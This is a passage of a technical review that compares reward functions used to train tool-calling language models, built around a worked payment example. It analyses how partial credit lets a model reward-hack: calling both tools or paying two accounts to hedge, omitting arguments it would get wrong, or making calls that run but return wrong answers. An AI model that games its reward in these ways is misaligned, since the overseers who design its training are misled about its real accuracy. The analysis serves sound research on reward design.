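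Other designers have prevented this. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) and Ni and colleagues compare each reference call only with calls to the same tool. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, matches calls by name before averaging their argument scores, so C should earn only the 0.2 given for format, out of a maximum of 1. The drawback is that C then earns the same as the weather call, even though the model that wrote C had read the recipient, the account and the amount correctly.

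### Calling both tools

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the user wanting to send a payment and wanting to request one, and it has the arguments right. If it calls both tools, one call is certain to match the reference, and ToolRL gives a reward of 3.4. If it calls only one, it has a 50% chance of choosing the right tool and earning 4. With same-name matching, the wrong tool earns −2, so the average reward is 1.0. Under the printed formula, the wrong tool earns 2.8, so the average is 3.4.

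Same-name matching therefore removes one way to earn reward from a wrong call but introduces another. Under the printed formula, a wrong guess loses so little reward that the model gains nothing from hedging. With same-name matching, hedging is worth 2.4 points more than a guess, and it remains the better choice until the model is more than 90% sure of one tool. With ten arguments, the threshold rises to about 96%, because the half point lost on the tool name becomes a smaller share of the total.

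The same calculation for other rewards gives quite different answers.

| Reward | Calling both | One 50/50 guess | Guessing pays more when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL, printed formula | 3.4 | 3.4 | 50% |
| ToolRL, same-name calls only | 3.4 | 1.0 | 90% |
| *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 87.5% |
| STAR, printed formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| STAR, pseudocode | 0.33 | 0.25 | 67% |
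| All-or-nothing, extra calls forbidden | 0 | 0.5 | never less |

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* subtracts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference. A wrong guess loses 0.8, so hedging with an extra call carries a much smaller penalty. The program also has an optional all-or-nothing mode, which awards 1.0 only when every reference call has an exact match. The description of this mode does not mention extra calls, so taken literally, it would give D the full reward and would not penalize hedging.

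Ni and colleagues divide the similarity score by the number of distinct calls in the response and the reference together, so adding a second guess to a correct call halves the reward. A model choosing among two, three or four equally likely tools earns the same on average whether it calls all of them or guesses one. If it considers one tool more likely, calling only that tool earns more. Their worked examples agree with this formula, but their pseudocode leaves out a subtraction that the formula contains. Without it, an exact call would earn only 0.5, and hedging would again earn more than guessing.

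A model can also hedge between argument values by making a call with each. ToolRL's name score, as printed, compares sets of names, so it ignores repetition. Two calls to `send_payment`, one to account 4417 and one to account 4471, earn the full 4 points, the same as the correct payment alone. A model that gives the two accounts equal probability would average 3.4 points by guessing one. Liang and colleagues and *SLCA-GRPO* count repeated names. If a repeated call halves the ToolRL name score, as a wrong tool does, paying both accounts also earns 3.4, and a model at even odds gains nothing by hedging.

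Abdelaziz and colleagues note that their credit for completed reference steps would on its own encourage verbosity, because every further call raises the chance of a match, so they also penalize surplus calls. How large the penalty should be depends on the tools. Searching two databases when one would do wastes a little time, whereas sending and requesting the same payment leaves someone to correct the transactions.

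### Values that are nearly right

ToolRL gives no credit for a nearly correct value. Rewards based on text similarity work differently. In STAR, the score for a predicted call p and a reference call g is

sim(p, g) = Σ s(pₖ, gₖ) / |keys(p) ∪ keys(g)|

where the sum runs over the arguments that both calls contain, and the denominator counts all the arguments in either. For numbers and true-or-false values, s is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. For strings, it is the ROUGE-L F1 score, a measure that researchers developed for comparing summaries. The program finds the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

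The sum of these scores over the matched calls then goes into

R_calls = Σ sim(p, g) / (|P| + |G| − |P ∩ G|)

where P and G are the model's calls and the reference calls, and |P ∩ G| is the number of matched pairs, on the reading that fits the worked examples.

The account number in the payment example is a string, and B has "4471" where the reference has "4417". If the program compares the two character by character, the longest common subsequence has three of the four digits, so the account scores 0.75 and the whole call earns (1 + 0.75 + 1) / 3, or 0.92. If it compares whole words, which is the usual way to compute ROUGE-L, the account scores 0 and the call earns 0.67. Ni and colleagues do not specify which they use. The choice matters less for longer numbers, since people often write them in blocks separated by spaces, and each block counts as a word. In an account number of four blocks,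 one wrong digit makes one of the four words wrong, and the call earns 0.92 again.

The same scoring applies when the right response is a written answer. In one of Ni and colleagues' examples, the right answer is a twelve-word sentence that gives an airport's code and its number of runways. An answer with the wrong number of runways would still earn 11/12 of the reward. A reminder that reads "do pay Ana before Friday" instead of "do not pay Ana before Friday" would score 0.91.

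Text similarity is still useful because an all-or-nothing reward can reject a call over a minor difference. Ni and colleagues show a call for A4 label templates that such a reward marks wrong because the model wrote "a4", and another that gets no credit because it omits an optional argument. Their reward gives full credit to the first and half credit to the second. They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same starting point three times with each of several rewards, and theirs worked better than the alternatives.

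| Reward | BFCL | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 50.83 | 37.43 |
| ToolRL | 49.01 | 43.00 |
| STAR | 51.80 | 52.11 |

ACEBench is a tool-calling benchmark with its own output format, so it tests how well a model adapts. The large gain there suggests that near-miss credit does not always ruin a model. But STAR's reward also differs from the others in its format check, its treatment of extra calls and its score for written answers, so text similarity may not have caused the gain. Neither average shows whether the model became less accurate with identifiers. A designer could keep the benefit by scoring messages and search queries on text similarity and requiring an exact match for account numbers.

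Fireworks AI's schema reward goes further and ignores argument values. It requires the right tool name, then divides the number of argument names that the call shares with the expected set by the number of distinct names across both. B earns full marks, and so would a call that paid 50,000 euros to a stranger. The kit also offers a score that combines the schema reward with a language model's judgment of the call. In the guide's first example, the schema reward has a weight of 0.6 and the judge 0.4, so B would earn 0.6 even if the judge gave it zero. Fireworks AI presents these scores mainly as a way to evaluate models, and the schema score works as a check on structure, but it becomes a problem if somebody uses it alone as a training reward. Abdelaziz and colleagues found the same gap in their measure of completed steps, which gives full credit for the right argument names with the wrong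 values, and they added a separate score for values.

*Tool-R0* computes the value score only over the arguments that both calls contain, so a model can earn more by leaving out an argument it would get wrong. If the model is sure to get the account number wrong, including it gives an argument-name score of 1 and a value score of 2/3, while leaving it out gives 0.8 and 1. Omission therefore earns more whenever the weight on values is more than 60% of the weight on argument names. In this case the flaw might do some good, because a payment tool would probably reject a call without an account number, and no money would be sent.

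### When partial credit changes the best policy

An exact call earns the maximum under all of these rewards, if STAR's reward is taken as its formula defines it. A model that could always identify the right call would therefore lose no reward by making it. The distortions come from uncertainty about which call is right, as with the two payment tools, and from limited skill, when a model can't produce the exact call. Two results from reinforcement learning theory make this more precise.

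Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the exact form of the potential-based bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged. They consider an agent that moves from state to state by taking actions. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, or potential, to each state. If the agent moves from state s to state s′, the bonus must be

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

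where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. With a bonus of this form, every policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and the reverse. The reason is that the bonuses cancel along the way. What the agent gains by entering a state it gives back on leaving, and the total depends only on where it started. The theorem also has a converse. For any bonus that is not of this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best.

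When an episode consists of a single tool call, the starting state is the prompt and the final state has a potential of zero by convention. The bonus is then −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response, so it has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Any partial credit that ranks B above E must therefore violate the condition, and the rewards of ToolRL, STAR, *Tool-R0*, Fireworks AI and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* all do. Treating each word of the call as a separate step doesn't change this, because a model could earn a bonus for writing the right tool name but would have to lose it again by the end of the call.

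By the converse, a reward that violates the condition does harm in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. The two payment tools are an example if the designers want an exact match. A model that can't tell the tools apart should then pick one, which is right half the time, because calling both is never right. Under ToolRL with same-name matching, however, calling both earns the highest expected reward.

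Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a proxy used in its place. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if a change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Suppose again that the true reward counts only exact matches. Under ToolRL, a model that always responds with B earns 2.8 but is never right, while a model that responds with A half the time and E half the time earns 1.0 and is right half the time. ToolRL's reward is therefore hackable. STAR's reward is also hackable, since it gives at least 0.67 to the first model and 0.5 to the second, and so is the Fireworks AI schema score, which gives the first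 model full marks.

This verdict is less damning than it sounds, because hardly any useful partial credit could pass the test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. ToolRL does pass if the test is limited to a single prompt and models that always give the same response to it, because no response scores above A. The definition also covers only whether hacking is possible, not whether training leads to it. A more informative way to compare rewards is by how sure a model must be before an honest guess beats hedging, which is 50% under one formula and 90% under another.

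### Whether exact calls drive out wrong ones

Supporters of partial credit can reply that wrong calls gain only while the rest of the group is worse, and that they fall below the group's mean reward once the model starts producing exact calls. On this view, partial credit helps the model learn to make exact calls and is no longer needed once it does.

The reply is correct for some groups and wrong for others. For example, a group might contain a call that scores 2.8 under ToolRL, such as B, along with exact calls and irrelevant ones.

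| Group | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, B | +1.73 | −0.58 | |
| A, A, A, B | +0.58 | −1.73 | |
| A, B, E, E | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| A, A, B, E | +0.73 | +0.24 | −1.70 |

In the last group, half the responses are exact, yet training still makes the wrong payment more likely. An exact call scores 1.2 points more than B, and an irrelevant one scores 4.8 points less. In a group of only these three types, B's advantage therefore turns negative only when exact calls outnumber irrelevant ones by more than four to one. In a group of four responses, a single irrelevant call is enough to keep B's advantage positive. For D, which scores 3.4, the ratio is nine to one. Training starts to discourage a nearly correct call mostly because very bad calls disappear, and less because exact calls become more common.

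As training proceeds, very bad calls should become rare, and then the reply holds, provided the model sometimes produces an exact call. The model learns nothing from a group of four Bs, and an all-or-nothing reward would not change that. Feng and colleagues found that in the middle and late stages of ToolRL training, rewards hardly varied within many groups, especially the rewards for argument names and values. Some of these groups must consist of exact calls, which is harmless. In others, the model may have settled on the same wrong call. Feng and colleagues drop examples with consistently low rewards from the update, along with those the model has mastered.

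The reply is weakest against hedging, because a model that can't tell two tools apart can't learn from one prompt which to choose on the next. Suppose it samples one call to each tool and two hedged responses, and ToolRL compares only calls with the same name. The rewards are 4, −2, 3.4 and 3.4, so the right guess gets an advantage of +0.74, the wrong one −1.72 and each hedged response +0.49. On the next prompt, which looks the same to the model, the user wants the other tool, and the two guesses swap advantages. Over both prompts, each guess averages −0.49 and hedging averages +0.49, even though both groups include an exact call.

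GRPO limits how far this goes. Once hedging is common, a typical group contains three hedged responses and one guess. A lucky guess beats the others by only 0.6 points and an unlucky one trails them by 5.4, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1.73 and −1.73. Over two such prompts, one with a lucky guess and one with an unlucky guess, the guesses' advantages average zero, and so do those of the hedged responses. The advantages therefore suggest that the preference for calling both tools weakens as the habit spreads, even though the average rewards suggest it would stay strong.

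## The case for stricter credit

Some developers keep the reference call as the standard but give less credit for partly correct calls. The strictest rule gives no credit unless the entire response is right. A milder approach, gating, gives credit for arguments only if the model chose the right tool.

### Exact match

Zhang, Dong and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, defend the strictest rule in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025). If c is the context and o the model's response, the reward is

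r(c, o) = 1 if the format is correct and the calls match the reference, otherwise 0

The format is correct if the response has its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its tool calls inside another. To check the match, the program parses the calls and compares the tool names and every argument, ignoring argument order. In the payment example, A gets a reward of 1 and B to F get 0.

They argue that requiring a strict match teaches the model to write calls that work, while partial credit encourages it to overfit to superficial cues such as formatting. The reward also depends only on the format and the final calls, so the model can develop its own way of reasoning without worked examples. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, raises a similar concern about programming tasks. Mistral tried rewarding code for the fraction of tests it passed, hoping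 for a richer signal, but worried that this would give a false signal to incorrect solutions.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models using GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, sampling five responses per prompt on examples from a cleaned pool of about 70,000. On BFCL's single-turn items, the 7B model improved from 76.95% to 84.82%, and the 14B model reached 85.97%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 83.97%. Both models also beat GPT-4o on API-Bank (81.28% and 82.19% against 77.16%), but not on ACEBench (82.34% and 86.00% against 87.00%). An all-or-nothing reward can evidently train a good model at these sizes. The 0.5B and 1.5B models gained much less, perhaps because they rarely produce an exact call to learn from.

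They also trained the 7B model with two finer rewards. One gave 0.2 for a correct reasoning format even if the call was wrong. The other gave a further 0.2 for the right tool name.

| Reward | Basic items | Live items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| Partial credit for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Partial credit for format and tool name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
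| All-or-nothing, reasoning format not required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of the all-or-nothing reward to less reward hacking. The live items fit that explanation best, since credit for the tool name lowered their score by about three points. But the same credit slightly raised the score on basic items, and the researchers report only one figure per setting, without counting the wrong calls each model made. Removing either the required reasoning format or the ToolACE data hurt performance more than either kind of partial credit did. Without the ToolACE data, the average fell to 82.01%.

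### Why ToolRL found the opposite

Qian and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they made the similarity term stricter. This need not contradict the Tool-N1 result, because the two experiments compared different rewards. Even the coarsest ToolRL reward keeps its separate format term, so a weather call still earns one point more than a broken one. That makes it more like the version of Tool-N1 with partial credit for format than the all-or-nothing version. Neither of the finer Tool-N1 rewards gives credit for arguments. B earns 0.4 under the more generous one, and so would a call to `send_payment` with every argument wrong. Partial credit for arguments and for incomplete sets of calls could be useful, as Qian and colleagues found, while credit for format or a tool name alone does harm.

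The models also started from different levels. Qian and colleagues compared strict and lenient rewards only on 1.5B and 3B models, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues only on a 7B model. In their respective tests, ToolRL's untrained 1.5B model scored 16.00% on basic items, and Tool-N1's untrained 7B model averaged 76.95%. If those scores were the chance of an exact call on every training prompt, half of the 1.5B model's groups of four would contain no exact call, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the 7B model's groups of five. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the true share of groups without an exact call is higher, but partial credit is much less necessary for a model as strong as the 7B one.

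Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same untrained 7B model scored 86.46% on basic items in the Tool-N1 tests but only 66.02% in the ToolRL tests. The most likely reason is the prompt and the output format it specifies, so the ToolRL models may have had more to learn about writing calls in the right format.

*MATCH*, a September 2026 paper from researchers at the phone maker Honor and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained the 7B model on the 4,000 ToolRL examples, once with ToolRL's reward and once with exact match. ToolRL's reward scored almost four points higher on both API-Bank and BFCL, so a capable starting model is not enough to make exact match the better choice. That leaves the training data and the prompts as possible explanations. Data can matter more than the choice among these reward designs. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*,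 a 4B model scored 76.6% on the xLAM test before training. Training with the same partial-credit reward raised its score to 83.3% when the data came from xLAM, but lowered it to 41.4% when the data came from ToolACE.

### When partial credit stalls learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason why partial credit can slow learning. In the simplest case they analyse, training raises a response's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) at a rate equal to

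probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model writes the exact payment call (A) 1% of the time and B 30% of the time, and everything else earns 0. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.8, the average reward is 0.25. A's logit then grows at 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, and B's at 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165. B's logit grows 22 times as fast because the model produces B more often, and this growth reduces the probability of A. If B earns nothing, the average reward is 0.01, so A's logit grows at 0.0099 and B's shrinks.

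A response with middling reward can provably stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough. Giving the middling response a lower reward than it deserves helps in this case.

Shang and colleagues then tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. Each prompt asked for a response that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some further runs, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit even though one was much easier, and the all-or-nothing reward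 failed. They conclude that neither design is always better.

The theory alone would predict that partial credit hurts small models most, since they produce far more near misses than exact calls, but Qian and colleagues found the reverse. One possible explanation is that the theorem assumes each update accounts for every possible response, whereas actual training uses a small sample. A model with a 1% chance of an exact call produces one in only about 4% of groups of four, and under an all-or-nothing reward it learns nothing from the other groups. The similarity between responses probably matters too. Shang and colleagues show that a middling response need not stop a model from learning the best one if the model represents the two similarly, and B differs from A by two digits. C may be harder to unlearn, because a model that has settled on `request_payment` must change the start of the call.

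### Gating in MATCH

*MATCH* accepts that an all-or-nothing reward is too sparse, but objects to credit leakage. Its reward compares each reference call with one of the model's calls and gives it a score s:

- s = 0 if the tool name is wrong
- s = 0.4 if only the tool name is right
- s = 0.7 if the set of argument names is also right, but at least one value is wrong
- s = 1 if all the values are right too

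The weights are 0.4 for the tool name, 0.3 for the argument names and 0.3 for the values, and the model earns each part only if it has earned the ones before it. The program averages the per-call score s over the reference calls, then adds a small constant if the format is correct and subtracts it if not. A response that lacks a required tool-call block gets a fixed penalty.

Without the format constant, A scores 1, B scores 0.7, and C and E score 0. C's correct account number no longer earns credit, which stops the credit leakage. B's score doesn't depend on how many arguments the tool takes, so a wrong account number lowers the score as much on a ten-field form as on a three-field one. Omitting a doubtful argument doesn't help, because it lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4. However, the values earn credit only as a set, so a call that sends 50,000 euros to the wrong account scores the same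 0.7 as B, although it has two wrong values instead of one.

D earns the full 1.0. For each reference call, the program picks the highest-scoring unused call to the same tool, and *MATCH* specifies that leftover calls get "no positive credit and no additional penalty". A model that can't tell whether the user wants to send or request money earns 1.0 by calling both tools and an average of 0.5 by guessing. However sure the model is, a single call never has a higher expected reward than calling both. Similarly, a model that can't tell which of two accounts to pay earns 1.0 by paying both. ToolRL takes off half a point for the extra tool name, so the gated reward is more lenient toward hedged calls than the reward it replaces. The training also leaves out examples where the right response is to make no call, so the reward never penalizes an unnecessary one.

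The pairing can also give a model too little reward. Suppose the user asks for two payments, and the model gets the first wrong and the second right. Compared with the first reference call, both of the model's calls score 0.7, because both have the right names and at least one wrong value. If the program breaks the tie by pairing the correct call with the first reference call, only the wrong call is left for the second. The reward is then 0.7 instead of the 0.85 that the best pairing would give.

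### What MATCH measured

The system also uses a curriculum that chooses training examples near the limit of the model's current ability, plus some harder ones. To separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the reward, the researchers trained the 7B model with each of three rewards, with and without the curriculum.

| Reward | API-Bank | BFCL | API-Bank, with curriculum | BFCL, with curriculum |
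|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.47 | 53.91 | 64.82 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 57.73 | 65.33 | 60.05 |
| Gated | 66.67 | 59.62 | 72.19 | 62.87 |

The gated reward did best in all four columns. The all-or-nothing reward did worst, and without the curriculum it left the model slightly below its untrained score on API-Bank (62.48%). The curriculum reduced ToolRL's lead over the all-or-nothing reward from 3.85 points to 0.51 on API-Bank, and from 3.82 to 2.67 on BFCL. That fits the sparse-signal argument, because prompts of suitable difficulty are more likely to produce a mixture of exact and inexact calls.

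The gated reward's lead over ToolRL's is less secure. The percentages imply an API-Bank test of 597 items, so the lead of 2.35 points without the curriculum is 14 items. When *MATCH* compared several sets of weights on API-Bank, all with the curriculum, changing them from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 lowered accuracy from 72.19% to 69.49%. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to matter that much, so a difference of two or three points may well be chance. The lead of almost seven points with the curriculum is more convincing.

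It is also unclear whether closing the leakage produced the gain. If the released ToolRL program already compares only calls to the same tool, and the researchers used that program, then C received no credit for its arguments in either training run. The gain would then have to come from something else, such as the smaller format term or the rule that values count only as a set.

The other experiments on the reward give little sign that rewarding calls like B less helps. Across the seven sets of weights, B receives between 0.4 and 0.8, and accuracy doesn't consistently rise or fall with that amount. Accuracy was lowest (69.32%) when B received the least and highest (72.50%) when B received 0.75. The researchers also removed the credit for values, so that B received as much as A. The resulting model scored 69.51% overall. It did slightly better than the model trained with the full reward on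 the two easier levels of API-Bank, but worse on the third (45.80% against 62.60%), where the model must plan a chain of calls. Apparently a 7B model mostly fills in simple values correctly without being rewarded for it.

*MATCH* measured accuracy but not gaming. It does not report how often models called the wrong tool under the additive reward, which would show whether they exploited the leakage, or how often they made extra calls under its own gated reward. The BFCL results do limit how much the model could have hedged by making extra calls. An extra call fails a basic single-turn item, and the model trained with the gated reward passed 88% of those even without the curriculum. Hedging could still be common on the harder items where the model is unsure, which is where it would increase the reward.

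### Multiplied scores in ToolRLA

Another way to make credit conditional is to multiply the component scores. Pengbo Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes an assistant for financial advisers, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It works through a task in several steps, and the reward covers the whole sequence. The correctness score is

R_cor = S_name × S_comp × S_acc

S_name is 0 if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise. S_comp is the share of the required tools that the model called, and S_acc is the accuracy of its arguments when the calls run in a test copy of the company's systems. The total reward is

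R = R_fmt + R_cor + R_eff + R_cpl

where R_fmt is 1 for a valid format and R_eff is 1 for a sequence of the ideal length, falling toward 0 as extra steps accumulate. R_cpl is 0, or −10 if the response breaks a financial rule, for instance by guaranteeing a return.

The payment example comes out as follows, taking S_acc as the share of correct arguments and counting each call as one step.

| Response | Tool-N1 | MATCH | ToolRLA, correctness | ToolRLA, total |
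|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B (wrong account) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| C (wrong tool) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D (both tools) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E (weather call) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F (broken off) | 0 | 0 or less | 0 | no positive reward |

The efficiency term solves the hedging problem in this case. Calling both tools earns 2, while guessing at even odds earns 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. But Liu adds format and efficiency outside the product, so a weather forecast still earns two-thirds of the maximum. The efficiency formula as printed also has no upper limit. A model that stopped after two steps of a four-step task, with both calls correct, would get 0.5 for correctness, 1.5 for efficiency and 1 for format, the same total of 3 as a model that finished the task. Liu gives the term's range as 0 to 1, so the program probably caps it.

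Liu tested the rewards on 500 real queries from the company. All the versions below start from the same kind of imitation training and omit the final training stage.

| Reward | Tasks completed | Tool-call errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 82% | 21% |
| Correctness scores added | 80% | 22% |
| Correctness scores multiplied | 88% | 15% |
| Multiplied, without the efficiency term | 85% | 17% |
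| Multiplied, without the compliance penalty | 87% | 15% |

The eight-point gap between the additive and multiplicative rewards corresponds to 40 queries and is the clearest published result in favour of conditional credit. Additive partial credit did no better here than a plain success-or-failure reward. Liu attributes this to the model learning, under the additive reward, to make up for wrong tools with good arguments. Critics of partial credit predict this behaviour, but Liu infers it from the totals and does not report how often either model chose the wrong tool. An analysis of 200 failures covers only the finished system, where the most common fault was a wrong argument value (39%). That system completes 91% of 500 queries, which leaves only 45 failures, so the 200 must include repeated attempts or other queries.

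The compliance penalty outweighs the rest of the reward. A response that is perfect except for a violation scores 3 − 10, or −7, while any compliant response scores at least 0. In GRPO, a penalty this large has the side effect that one violation in a group can make training favour wrong-tool responses. In a group of eight with one exact response and seven like C, the exact one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. If one of the seven also breaks a financial rule and scores −7, as an otherwise perfect response with a violation would, the exact response's advantage falls to +0.66 and the six remaining wrong-tool responses rise to +0.33. Liu reports that violations fell below 3% of responses after 1,000 steps, but at 3% about a fifth of groups of eight would still contain one.

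The penalty also applies only to what the checker detects. In one case, the checker passed the model's unsupported guess that a client who had withdrawn money might be losing confidence in the market. Liu dealt with such cases in the final stage by training on pairs of answers that compliance officers had ranked.

### When one factor is zero

Multiplying the component scores changes what the model can learn from a wrong call. In ToolRLA, raising the argument accuracy by 0.1 raises the correctness score by 0.1 × S_name × S_comp. If the model has called none of the required tools, S_comp is 0 and better arguments don't raise the score. MATCH also gives no credit for better arguments in that case. Suppose a group contains two responses like C, one like E and one like B. MATCH gives 0.7 to B and 0 to the others, so B gets an advantage of +1.73, the others get −0.58, and the model learns to prefer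 `send_payment`. The printed ToolRL formula gives 2.8 to B and to both calls like C, and −2 to E. All three payment calls then get an advantage of +0.58, so the model learns only to avoid the weather tool.

This works only if some response in the group uses the right tool. If the group has three calls like C and one like E, MATCH gives all of them 0 and the model learns nothing, as under an all-or-nothing reward. The printed ToolRL formula would reinforce `request_payment` here, which is surely worse than making no update. But MATCH also gives the model no credit for reading the account number correctly. Even in the mixed group, GRPO lowers the probability of C as a whole, including its correct arguments.

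When all the factors are above zero, raising the lowest one by a given amount increases their product the most. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.243. Raising the 0.3 by 0.1 adds 0.081, while raising one of the others by the same amount adds 0.027. An average of the three would rise by 0.033 in either case. A product therefore makes it harder for a model to earn a high reward by relying on the parts it already does well.

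A zero in the product can also leave the terms outside it to determine what the model learns. If every response in a ToolRLA group has a correctness score of 0, the rewards can differ only in format, efficiency and compliance, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies those differences. The model then learns to take fewer steps without making its calls more correct. A fault in the scoring program can cause the same problem. Liu mentions that the accuracy score was once zero for two days because the company had renamed a data field. Any training in that period would have received no signal about correctness. *R2IF* (2026) multiplies format by exact match and gives the result a weight of 3 so that softer reward terms don't dominate. The weight has no effect in a group without an exact call, because the product is 0 for every response.

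Designers must also choose how abruptly to remove credit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which tries to shorten models' responses, points out that multiplying secondary credit by the main reward is equivalent to gating it when the main reward is 0 or 1. With a continuous main reward, a gate needs a threshold, and a tiny improvement that crosses it adds all the secondary credit at once. When a learned model of human preferences supplied the main reward, multiplying kept that reward as high as plain GRPO did while shortening the responses. Gates with various thresholds did worse and made the responses too short.

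Gating a reward also weakens its effect. In the mathematics experiments of Liu, Dong and colleagues, giving the length reward only to correct answers under GRPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

The same applies to penalties. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, replaces a plain sum with

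R = f + f · σ(f) · aux

where f is the F1 score of the answer, a measure of its overlap with the correct one, and σ is the logistic function. The term aux combines credit for grounding the answer in evidence with penalties for cost and redundant steps. The multiplier f · σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a wrong answer earns nothing for good habits. It also pays nothing for bad ones. A model that gets the answer wrong after one search and a model that gets it wrong after twenty both score 0. That may be acceptable for searches, but a tool that moves money needs a penalty that still applies when the answer is wrong, as ToolRLA's compliance penalty does.

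## The case for judging calls by running them

Exact match and gating reduce the credit for wrong calls, but they still compare the model's call with a stored reference. Some researchers think this comparison is the real mistake, because a call can differ from the reference and still do what the user asked, or closely resemble it and do something else. They propose running the call and basing the reward on what happens.

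### Correct calls that don't match

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, give the example of a user looking for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The model can find the city's restaurants and filter them by cuisine and then by rating, or apply the filters in the opposite order. Both orders give the same list.

A reference contains only one of these orders. In their notation, a call takes an earlier call's output as an argument by naming its position, so reversing the filters changes two of the five argument values in the sequence. The ToolRL formula gives the reversed order 7 of 9 similarity points and a total of 2.67 out of 4, less than the 2.8 it gives for paying the wrong account. The gated reward in *MATCH* gives it 0.8 out of 1, and an all-or-nothing reward gives it 0. If a group contains two responses in each order, all three rewards give the reversed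 order an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

Besides differing in order, equally good calls can have different values for arguments such as `limit`, the maximum number of search results, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvFactory*.

A strict comparison can reject many calls that are equivalent to the reference, as an audit in *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, shows. Two reviewers examined 100 calls that the benchmark's strict matching rule accepted and 100 that it rejected. They agreed with all the acceptances, but judged an estimated 87.1% and 91.4% of the rejected calls equivalent to the reference. The strict rule accepted 57.9% of the benchmark's 1,133 calls. A more tolerant matcher, built from the tool descriptions after the audit, accepted 88.3%, and both reviewers approved every call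 in their sample that it accepted. Because the audit shaped that matcher, these results somewhat overstate its accuracy. Still, much of the problem in this benchmark came from a crude comparison, which developers can improve without running any calls.

A better matcher doesn't help when the reference call is wrong, because a model trained to match that call gets the most reward by copying its error. *Switchcraft* found wrong tools and wrong argument values among the reference calls of ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational examples. Kulkarni and colleagues found that reference calls in xLAM, one of the sources of the ToolRL training data, frequently contradict the descriptions of the tools they call.

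### TIER

TIER (May 2026) needs an expected answer for each question but no expected sequence of calls. Its reward is

R = (R_format + R_schema + R_exec + R_answer) / 10

R_format is 1 if the program can parse the whole response. If it can't, the response earns nothing.

R_schema checks the calls against the tools' descriptions and is worth up to 3 points, one each for tool names, argument names and value types. If any call uses a tool that doesn't exist, R_schema is 0. The points for argument names and value types each fall by 0.25 for every mismatch.

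R_exec is 1 if every call runs without an error and 0 otherwise. Kulkarni and colleagues made this term all-or-nothing because later calls often depend on earlier ones, so a failure in the middle of a chain can make the rest useless. R_answer is 5 if the final output matches the expected answer and 0 if not.

The paper reports that lower answer weights led to reward hacking, in which the model made valid calls that ran but gave wrong answers, and that training stalled before the answer term could take effect. It gives no figures for this in the main text or the appendices, and it lists sensitivity to the weights among the topics left unexplored.

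The arithmetic of GRPO does make the statement plausible. Consider a group of A, B, E and F in which B and E run but give wrong answers. Before scaling, the rewards are 10, 5, 5 and 0, so B and E are exactly at the mean and training leaves them alone. If the answer were worth 1 point instead of 5, the rewards would be 6, 5, 5 and 0, and B and E would each get an advantage of +0.43. With an answer weight of w, training reinforces calls that run but give wrong answers whenever

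5 × (number of broken responses) > w × (number of correct responses)

A heavy answer weight therefore protects against such calls only in groups that contain a correct answer. If a group contains only weather calls and broken ones, training still reinforces the weather calls, as it does under ToolRL.

### Results on DepthBench

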